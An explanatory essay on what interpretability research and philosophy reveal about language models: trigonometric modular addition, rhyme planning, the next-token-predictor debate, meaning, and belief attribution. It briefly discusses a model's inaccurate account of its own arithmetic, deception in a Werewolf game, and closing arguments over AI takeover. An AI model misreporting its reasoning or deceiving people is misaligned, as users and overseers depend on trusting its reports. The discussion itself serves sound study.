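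Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, use Marr's levels to explain what engineers don't know about a neural network. Engineers know the hardware and the series of multiplications exactly, but they usually don't know what procedure the trained weights carry out. Similarly, someone can know every instruction a computer chip can perform without knowing whether it is running a payroll program or a chess game. Researchers have worked out the procedure for a few networks.

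### Adding 50 and 80 on a dial

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which becomes 17. The researchers gave the network no rule for adding and presented each number as an arbitrary symbol. They trained it on the right answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

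They then studied the trained weights and found that the network was using trigonometry. Imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, about 3.19° apart. The network's method, on one such dial, is:

1. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle. The angle for 50 is 159.3° and the angle for 80 is 254.9°.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar one for sines. Here that gives (−0.935)(−0.261) − (0.354)(−0.965) ≈ 0.586, which is the cosine of 54.2°. The two angles add up to 414.2°, and taking away a full turn leaves 54.2°, the angle for 17. The network needs no separate step for subtracting 113, because the dial goes round.
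3. It scores every possible answer from 0 to 112 by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The score for 17 is 1, the highest possible, because the difference is zero.

One slow dial would leave little room for error, since 16 and 18 would both score 0.998. The network instead uses five faster dials, on which adding 1 moves the pointer by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks, and adds up the scores. If all five dials count equally, the scores for three possible answers are:

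| Answer | Dial 14 | Dial 35 | Dial 41 | Dial 42 | Dial 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The next best candidates after 17 are 33 and 1, which both score 2.6. They fit well on three of the dials but badly on the dial that moves 52 marks.

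Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on the pattern in its weights, since the pattern could be a side effect of something else. When they deleted the five dials' contributions, the network did worse than random guessing. When they kept those contributions and deleted everything else from its final scores, its loss, a measure of error, fell by 70%. They also replaced the outputs of 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and its accuracy did not change.

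Later researchers found that other networks trained on the same task can work differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes an alternative called the "pizza", which Zhong and colleagues identified in 2023. A pizza network treats the two numbers' points on the dial as arrows and adds the arrows instead of adding the angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network carry out a rough version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number below 20 that leaves 1 when divided by 4 and 2 when divided by 5. The algorithm, like the hardware, can therefore have more than one correct account.

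Multiplication modulo 113 seemed to need a much more complicated method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the way researchers had analysed the networks. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition (100 × 1,000 becomes 2 + 3), and a network trained on this task uses a version of this trick. Failing to find a simple procedure in a network is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

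### Whether the network adds

The network does add, even though it does so by rotating points and comparing cosines. Turning a dial with 113 positions by one number and then by another is a way of adding modulo 113, just as carrying digits is a way of adding on paper. The trigonometry explains how the network gets the right sum, including for nearly 9,000 pairs that were not in its training data. This explanation reduces the network's addition to trigonometry, as physics reduces heat to the motion of molecules.

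The same network multiplied matrices of the same sizes throughout training, but early on it worked in a way that would have supported the critic. It had memorised the answers to the training pairs, so it got those right and most other pairs wrong. A researcher who stopped the training then and studied the weights could fairly have said that the network was recalling sums rather than adding. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

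Nanda and colleagues also found that the trigonometric method began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the test results improved. Someone who examined the network's internal workings could therefore have seen the ability developing before it showed up in the tests. This early warning would be very useful if the ability were dangerous, although the researchers could not predict when the test results would improve.

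The network cannot count apples or add 200 to anything, so someone could argue that it does not add. As with the pocket calculator, that objection would not depend on how the network computes its sums.

### Rhymes and sums in a language model

Language models are much harder to study, partly because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features strengthened which others, then changed some features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

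In one test, researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote words that led towards "habit" instead.

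The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. A line about moonlight that had ended with "the peaceful night" now ended with "a lone white rabbit". The model had changed the earlier words to suit the new ending, so it was goal-directed in the ordinary sense, at least for the length of a line. Chess networks look ahead in a similar way, but this network was trained mainly on text.

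The model's arithmetic was less like a person's. To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the answer at about 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model can add without being able to explain how, just as cricketers catch balls without knowing how their brains calculate the path. But the wrong explanation shows that asking a model how it works is an unreliable way to find out, which matters to anyone checking whether a model is safe.

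One of the features for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model processed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A table of memorised sums would not explain why the same feature also helps to predict a journal volume's publication year.

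According to Queloz and Beckmann, Feucht and colleagues showed in 2026 that one of Meta's Llama models has an even more widely shared procedure, which uses the same 28 neurons to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When asked what month comes eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts this to February. These neurons represent numbers on several circles at once, much as the small network did.

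In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning. Something inside the model must cause it both to write a particular word later and to choose earlier words that fit. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but that is not a plan if it would have written "is" next anyway. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The smallest models always chose "a". The largest of the five models whose internals they examined usually got "an" right, and did worse when they suppressed its features for the planned word. In rhyming couplets, however, even the large models seldom chose earlier words to suit the rhyme, so the result for Claude may not hold for language models in general.

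Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they presented cases in which it had worked. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems. The second network only approximates the original model, so the experiments on the original are more convincing evidence. We have good reason to believe that the model sometimes plans a rhyme, but we can't tell from this evidence how often it plans anything else.

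### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings like these support three levels of understanding. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected.

The first level is conceptual. For instance, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers raised the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge.

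The second level is keeping track of facts about the world. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read from its internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held one of the current player's discs, or held one of the opponent's. When they changed a disc in this internal record, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

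Beckmann and Queloz's third level of understanding is grasping a principle that connects many facts, and their main example is the modular addition network. They think it meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. This seems too generous, because a pocket calculator also applies a compact procedure to sums it has never been given, and hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic. They could reply that engineers gave the calculator its procedure, while the network replaced its memorised answers with a method it learned in training. But then the network's understanding would depend partly on its history, which many people would dispute.

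They also stress that language models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages and crude shortcuts to general procedures, all running at once. Even Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough. A right answer alone therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced it. This account is more useful than a single verdict on whether models understand, because people who rely on a model need to know which questions it answers by a sound method. The account does not answer Searle's Chinese room argument, which applies to these procedures as much as to any others.

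### Whether interpretability can reveal mental states

This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, deny that it can help us discover the mental states of language models. They do think that ChatGPT understands questions and has beliefs, but they start from ordinary observations of what it does, such as that it understands a question about the capital of France.

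The human case gives their position some support. People knew that their friends had beliefs long before anyone had seen a neuron, and a brain scan would not show that they were wrong. Interpretability researchers also rely on behaviour when they label a feature "rabbit", because they choose the label from the texts that activate the feature and the words it makes more likely. Whether such a feature is an intention to write "rabbit" depends on what an intention is, which experiments on the model alone cannot settle.

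Once someone has said what an intention or a belief would have to do, an experiment can test whether anything in the model does it. Hanna and Ameisen defined planning before looking for it. The couplet about the rabbit would read the same if the model had found the rhyme at the last moment, so the poem alone could not show that the model had planned ahead. If mental states depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour, as Block holds, then interpretability is relevant to them. If behaviour alone is enough, interpretability can still help us predict what the model will do next.

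### Evidence for an ability and against it

In 2025 Eshuijs and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether film reviews were favourable, and it did so reliably. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the researchers then found that it was relying on the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad reviews. Swapping one name for another often reversed its judgement. This mechanism is evidence that the model lacked the ability to judge a review, because an actor's name should make no difference. The researchers could have tried swapping names without looking inside the model, but they knew to try it because they had found the mechanism.

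Poor performance can also mislead people. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the turns of taxi journeys in Manhattan. Its routes sometimes implied impossible streets, and it did much worse when they forced it to take detours, so they concluded that it was far from having learned the true map. Queloz, Beckmann and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the network's internal numbers. The network made mistakes because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on the map. In another study, models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. In both cases, the network had part of what the task required but did not use it reliably.

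Finding that a model uses a crude shortcut does not show that it lacks an ability. The rough estimate of 92 is a poor answer to 36 plus 59 by itself, but the model gets the exact answer by combining it with the last digit. Finding that a known procedure is inactive does not show this either, because the network may have another way to do the task. In a 2026 study of GPT-2, an early language model, Chen and colleagues searched twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task without the rest of the network. They found several sets with little overlap, and no single connection was indispensable.

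Researchers can show that a network has an ability by finding one procedure that would give the right results in new cases and showing that the network's output depends on it, but to show that the network lacks the ability, they have to rule out every procedure that could produce those results. Someone can do this for ELIZA by reading its script in an afternoon, but nobody can yet do it for a large language model. Interpretability is therefore better for showing that such a model has a dangerous ability than for proving that it has none.

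## Language models described as next-token predictors

People who say that a language model "just predicts the next token" usually mean that it cannot reason, plan or understand anything. Most of them have not examined the network, so their claim depends on next-token prediction itself ruling out these abilities. But the phrase can refer to how developers train a model, to the form of its output, or to what happens inside it, and we may learn little about one of these from the others.

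### Three meanings of the phrase

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, a stage they call pretraining. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty.

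The finished model still produces a list of probabilities. A program picks one token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the model again. We can describe anything that writes text in this way, because the probability of a whole text is always a product:

P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂),

and so on for longer texts. Here P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) is the probability of the third word given the first two. In principle, we could describe a novelist by listing how likely she is to write each word after every possible opening. The form of the output therefore doesn't limit what a writer can say, though a particular model may have other limits, such as how much computation it can do for each token.

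Calling a language model a next-token predictor explains almost nothing about what happens inside it. The phrase applies both to a program that only counts how often each word follows the one before it and to a model that works out a sum before printing the answer. Scott Alexander's blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the example of line breaks. A line break is a token, so working out where a line will end is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that the company's model Claude does this by representing the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in six-dimensional space, then rotating such curves to compare that number with the expected length of the line.

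Success at predicting tokens is also a poor measure of general ability. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared how well people and models guess the next token of web text. The people did consistently worse than GPT-2-large, a fairly small model from 2019 that was far worse than people at answering questions.

A good predictor may also have an ability that it doesn't display. Gilestro describes a model trained only on the written moves of chess games. Its internal numbers recorded where the pieces were and how skilled the players seemed to be. Estimating skill helps with prediction because weak players make moves that strong players would avoid. A perfect predictor would therefore blunder when continuing a beginner's game, even if it represented a better move internally.

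In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski and colleagues (2024) quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's remark that many tasks that demand intelligence in people can be reduced to next-token prediction, given a good enough model. "Reduced" has its computer science sense here, meaning that a system that predicts tokens well enough could also do those tasks. If Shanahan is right, calling such a system a next-token predictor is no reason to doubt that it can do them. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is already an arithmetic problem.

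Some facts about tokens do explain particular mistakes. Early chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's. A model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception rather than of thought. As with ELIZA, knowing how the mechanism works helps us predict a specific error, while knowing only that a model predicts tokens does not.

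### Training after pretraining

A base model, which has had only pretraining, behaves very differently from a chatbot. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, which continued the sentence with invented details about a president who had resigned. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", the model treated the instruction as part of the passage and continued with a story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents. A modern chatbot given the same instruction wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president in 1880.

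Developers train a model further after pretraining in two main ways. In instruction tuning, they train it on instructions followed by good responses, often using the same penalty as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and receives a score, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model that estimates which answers people prefer, or from a rule that checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

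Reinforcement learning changes what the developers are optimising. On a web page, "What is 17 × 24?" might be followed by the next question on a worksheet, and a good base model would give that a high probability. If the developers reward correct answers, the model will learn to write "408", however rarely that follows the question on the web. "Predict" is a misleading word for what the model does during this kind of reinforcement learning, because there is no actual next token to predict, as there is in pretraining. The model's probabilities determine which answer it writes, and the developers reward the answer if it is correct.

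One reader of Piper's article objected that models remain next-token predictors at every stage, that later training only shifts their predictions, and that almost all their information comes from the base model. The reader is right that the output is still a next-token prediction. Pretraining also used the vast majority of the data and computing power, at least for models up to 2025. Piper's comparison is limited because it relies on GPT-2, which she acknowledges is a very weak model. A larger base model will often answer a question correctly if the question follows a list of other questions with their answers. Later training may therefore change how a model uses its knowledge more than how much knowledge it has. But none of this shows that developers still optimise models only for predicting text.

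Piper also asked a chatbot for grammatical text that would be hard to predict, and it wrote some. A defender of the phrase could fairly reply that surprising text is the most likely response to such a request. But the same reply would apply to anything the model wrote, so it gives no reason to think that the model lacks an ability.

Alexander argues that calling a language model a next-token predictor would be misleading even if prediction were its only training objective. Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, but someone doing a maths problem is not thinking about sex, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. He adds that, according to a theory called predictive coding, human brains also learn by prediction, constantly predicting the next sensory input and adjusting when they are wrong. It is an open question how much of human learning this theory explains, but his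 comparison with evolution doesn't depend on it.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, make a similar comparison by jokingly calling humans "just next-child producers". They concede that evolution may have been better suited to producing minds, because our ancestors competed for resources in a world perhaps richer than online text. The comparison therefore shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated mind, but not that predicting text will do so. Hussain and colleagues separately suggest that it might, because people wrote most of the training text for reasons, and a model that represents those reasons should be better at predicting what they wrote.

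### Text without a speaker

The best arguments against attributing minds to language models don't depend on calling them "just" next-token predictors. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots". Their paper also discussed the environmental impact of training, biases in the data and the risk that fluent text would mislead people. Grzankowski and colleagues quote its central claim about minds, that the text a language model produces is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Someone who shouts "The bridge is out!" has a driver in mind and wants her to stop. According to Bender and her co-authors, a language model has never shared a thought with a listener, so when it prints the same words, the reader supplies all the meaning.

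The computer scientist Cal Newport made a more mechanical argument in The New Yorker in 2023, which Cappelen and Dever quote at length. He wrote that ChatGPT's brilliance came from "the relentless churning of endless multiplications". He argued that it imitated rather than created, and that it had no persistent state, no memory of past conversations, and no model of its surroundings that it updated with new information. His argument is better than only saying "it just predicts tokens" because he names specific things that are missing, and we can check whether they still are.

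*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory. A model's weights hold a compressed record of its training text and do not change in ordinary use. The text of the current conversation serves as working memory. The software around the model can also store documents and past conversations and insert them into later prompts. Newport is right that chatting with a model doesn't change its weights, but a chatbot with such storage does keep information between conversations.

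Newport's claim about surroundings was already doubtful in 2023, since Othello-GPT kept track of a changing board. Later evidence also counts against the claim that models only imitate. Gilestro reports that in 2026 an agent built on Google's Gemini worked through 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found new solutions to five. Nobody had written these solutions before, so the agent could not have copied them. Newport could answer that it recombined known techniques, but most human proofs do the same.

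### Which bat is stuck in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, develop Bender's kind of argument in much more detail. It has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have those intentions.

It follows that a model's words have no literal meaning. To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that a woman called Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, the meaning of "bat" came from her intention and not from her listeners' interpretation. They argue that this applies to all words, because any set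 of sounds could belong to countless possible languages. Sita's intention doesn't have to be conscious, and she has one if a thought about the animal explains why she said what she did.

They support the second premise in several ways. A model turns text into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They add that developers train models "from start to finish" to predict tokens, so any intentions a model had would be about tokens. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word statistics as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on its writing would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English.

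The first of these reasons applies only to the start of the process. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that older systems gave a word such as "bank" one fixed list of numbers, whether it meant a river bank or a financial one. Modern models use self-attention to take the surrounding words into account. "Bat" starts with the same numbers in every sentence, but later layers can represent it differently in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for being correct or helpful, has made the second reason out of date.

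The imaginary community is a harder problem. One reply is that two people with identical brains could also mean different things by the same word if they had learned it from different communities. The case of identical weights would then show only that what a model means depends partly on its history, as may be true of people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version of this reply in which a student reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, and the student knows nothing else about Peano, but she is still talking about Peano when she repeats the claim. On this view, the names a model uses can get their meanings from the people who wrote its training text.

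They answer that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. But they also say that an intention can be as simple as a thought that explains someone's words. Interpretability researchers have found internal states that explain a model's words, such as the "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that this feature is a thought about rabbits, because they don't think anything in a model carries information about what words refer to. Whether the feature carries such information depends on what connects an internal state to the world, which Searle and Fodor disagreed about.

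Even if their argument succeeds, it is about meaning rather than intelligence or danger. They compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form a sentence, and accept that people can learn things by treating the output as meaningful. One of their examples is asking how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University by subway. A model that reliably answers such questions is useful to travellers whether or not its words have literal meaning, and one that tells a patient to take ten times the right dose is just as harmful either way.

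### What the word "just" adds

Cappelen and Dever collect dismissals such as "autocomplete on steroids" and "spicy autocomplete", and call the reasoning behind them the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the closely related mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability because we can describe its operations in simpler terms.

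Cappelen and Dever also consider a stronger version of the argument. It adds the premise that next-token prediction fully explains everything the system does, and concludes that the system is just a next-token predictor. They reply that nobody has given such an explanation, and that doing so would be a massive undertaking. They also argue that if "everything the system does" includes understanding questions, then the sceptic has explained the model's understanding instead of denying it. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed from the start that the model understands nothing.

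The first reply is right, but the dilemma overlooks an option. A sceptic can describe which strings a program prints in response to other strings, and leave open whether it understands them. ELIZA's script is a complete explanation of this kind, but it is evidence against understanding because it shows that the program ignores words such as "not", rather than because the explanation is complete. A sceptic about language models needs to find a similar failure in how they process text.

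Hussain and colleagues use the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's label "Justaism" for dismissals that don't specify what a model lacks. They discuss two kinds, "it's just a next-token predictor" and "it's just a machine". The second can be true by definition if thinking means something that only humans do, but then it has no bearing on what machines can do. They sensibly exempt critics who identify specific weaknesses in models, and those who give a theoretical argument, such as Searle and Bender.

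Gilestro proposes seven tests for telling such dismissals from reasonable doubt. He thinks failing any of the first three shows that something is wrong. A dismissal fails these if no evidence would change the critic's mind, if the critic claims that something unobservable is missing, or if the conclusion follows simply from what kind of thing the system is. The other four are warning signs that matter only as a pattern: holding machines to a standard that people don't meet, changing the criteria once a machine has met them, dismissing a performance because of the mechanism behind it, and dismissing it because the system learned from examples.

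He gives a 2025 study as an example of the double standard. Six language models rated the credibility of news sources and agreed with experts 85–97% of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. The researchers called the models' performance an illusion of knowledge because they thought it came from word associations. This could be a good criticism if it predicted which new sources the models would misjudge. Without such a prediction, it is odd to count the method against the models and not against the people who did much worse.

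Gilestro condenses the first three tests into a single question. If models keep improving until they match or exceed experts at unfamiliar tasks, at what point would the sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? The sceptic should specify in advance something testable that would also count as intelligence in a person or an animal.

This question is fair for claims about abilities but less suitable for claims about meaning. Someone can reasonably deny that a forged banknote is money, however many shops accept it. Gilestro allows for this by limiting his argument to intelligence in roughly Legg and Hutter's sense. His question also applies to people who think models have minds. Cappelen and Dever argue that a model's mistakes don't show that it lacks a mind, since children make bizarre mistakes too. That is true of most single mistakes, but they should be able to say what pattern of failures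 would change their view.

### A model that passes a false-belief task

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In a well-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" seems to have kept track of what Sally believes. Suppose a language model gives the same answer, and someone objects that it only predicts tokens.

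As a superfluity argument, this has to offer an explanation that competes with the idea that the model represents Sally's belief, and that is better. "It predicts tokens" doesn't compete, because a model could predict the right token by representing her belief. Other explanations do compete. The model might have memorised the answer, since the story appears in many textbooks, or it might follow a crude rule such as naming the first container in the story. New versions of the story can separate these hypotheses:

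| Version of the story | Right answer | If it memorised the original | If it names the first container | If it tracks what the character believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the marble | Box | Basket | Basket | Box |
| Sally moves the marble from the basket to a drawer before leaving | Drawer | Basket | Basket | Drawer |
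| A cook leaves a lemon in a jar, and a waiter moves it to a bag | Jar | No reliable answer | Jar | Jar |

A next-token predictor could produce any of these answers. Grzankowski and colleagues make the same point about a critic who expects models to fail when someone changes the story slightly. That expectation comes from the hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns, not from the fact that it predicts tokens.

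The evidence from early models was mixed. Ullman found in 2023 that small changes to such stories could make models fail. In 2024 Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tasks, and Gilestro reports that GPT-4 did at least as well as the people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising tactless remarks, apparently because it was too cautious about giving a definite answer.

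A failure on one new version doesn't settle the matter either. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models often gave that answer even when someone had changed the story so that the mother died. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say "two", although they know it was Noah's Ark. A question that sounds familiar can prompt the usual answer from someone who could work out the right one.

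The critic could instead make an exclusion argument, that a model cannot represent Sally's belief because it has never shared a thought with anyone. The critic then needs a reason to think that such a history is necessary. It doesn't seem necessary for tracking a character's beliefs in a story, since a system could learn from many stories how people act when they have missed something. The critic also has to show that models haven't learned this. Grzankowski and colleagues think it plausible that they have, especially when developers reward them for answers that people prefer. Whatever we call the ability, a system that keeps track of what a person doesn't know can deceive that person more easily.

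### Reports of experience

Deflationists have a much better argument when a model says that it is lonely or in pain. Its training text contains many descriptions of loneliness and pain by people who felt them, so a model that had learned to write like those people would produce convincing reports whether or not it felt anything. If a report is about equally likely either way, it should barely change our opinion about whether the model has feelings. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this explanation plausibly competes with the idea that the model is conscious, and they recommend much more caution about consciousness than about beliefs.

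The same argument doesn't work for arithmetic. A model can't get new sums right just by imitating how people sound when they do them. It needs some procedure that gives the right answers. We can check those answers, but a false report of pain can read exactly like a true one. The argument therefore applies to outputs that a model could produce equally well without being in the state it reports.

If a language model writes "I only want to help you", the sentence is weak evidence of what it will do, because people and fictional characters often say such things and the model may be imitating them. But if the model keeps finding new ways to reach an outcome when someone blocks the old ones, imitation of how people talk about their goals is not enough to explain its success.

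The argument also does not show that models feel nothing. It shows only that a model's claim to have feelings is poor evidence that it does. A model's claim to have no feelings is no better as evidence, since its developers may have trained it to say so. A report of experience would be stronger evidence if it came from a model that had never read a description of experience.

### Whether attributing beliefs predicts what models do

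Beliefs are easier to test than experiences, because they should affect many different decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing a degree of belief to a model lets someone predict its answers to other questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

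They asked 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions, including whether to accept certain bets. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having the disease. A bet that wins four points if the patient has it and loses one point otherwise is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points on average, so the model should accept it. If the bet wins only two points, it is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, and the model should refuse. The 30% estimate therefore predicts both decisions.

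In the analysis, Smolin and Wilder inferred one such number, z, for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z)).

P is the probability that the model answers yes, and a and b are constants that they estimated for each question. They required b to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without this restriction, a single number could encode any pattern of answers.

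Smolin and Wilder measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the models' answers. They remained accurate for kinds of decision and subject areas that the researchers had left out when estimating the constants. Replacing the single number with two did not detectably improve the predictions.

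Weaker models were much less predictable. They also tended to answer equivalent questions differently. For example, they required more confidence before taking an action if the question described it as a bet. Such effects had largely disappeared in the strongest model. The weaker models and the strongest one all predict tokens, so no one could have used that description to tell which would be consistent.

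Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept these results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A simple medical calculator that worked out a risk score and compared it with a threshold would also do very well on the kidney questions, and few people would say it believes anything about the patient. The models are more impressive because they worked from written descriptions in three very different areas, but the experiment covered only single decisions about questions with two possible answers.

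The probability a model gave also depended on what it had just written. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times, and differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave. An observer may therefore have to attribute a belief to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general.

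Attributing beliefs to a language model can help people detect deception, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Suppose a model playing Werewolf tells the other players that someone is innocent. If its bets and votes all fit a 90% belief that he is the werewolf, that is evidence that the model is misleading them. If they fit a 10% belief instead, the model more likely made an honest mistake, even though it is predicting tokens in both cases.

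## AI agents that broke into outside systems

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used a mechanistic description of AI to argue that it will not turn on us. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He wrote that evolution has not prepared AI for a struggle to survive, because AI is only "math – code – computers", which people build, own, use and control. He added that AI has no wants or goals because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

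The part about wants resembles Samuel's 1960 argument that a machine without a will can't threaten us, and a guided missile is again a counterexample. The part about control is a separate claim about how people run particular machines. It doesn't follow from AI being mathematics, and we can check it against what those machines have done.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, respond to the claim that AI is only mathematics in *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI is a physical machine whose operations people can describe mathematically, and that it can affect the world if people read its outputs or someone connects it to a robot. The page includes a joke image about surviving a tiger attack by remembering that the tiger is just atoms and biochemical reactions.

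Like the brain comparison, the joke refutes only a general claim, here that anything made of simple steps is harmless. Whether a particular tiger is dangerous depends on its teeth, whether it is hungry and whether its cage is locked. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask why being made of math should stop AIs from doing more complex things in the future, when it hasn't stopped them from playing chess or driving cars. This doesn't fully answer Andreessen, who could reply that he doubts AI's motives, not its abilities.

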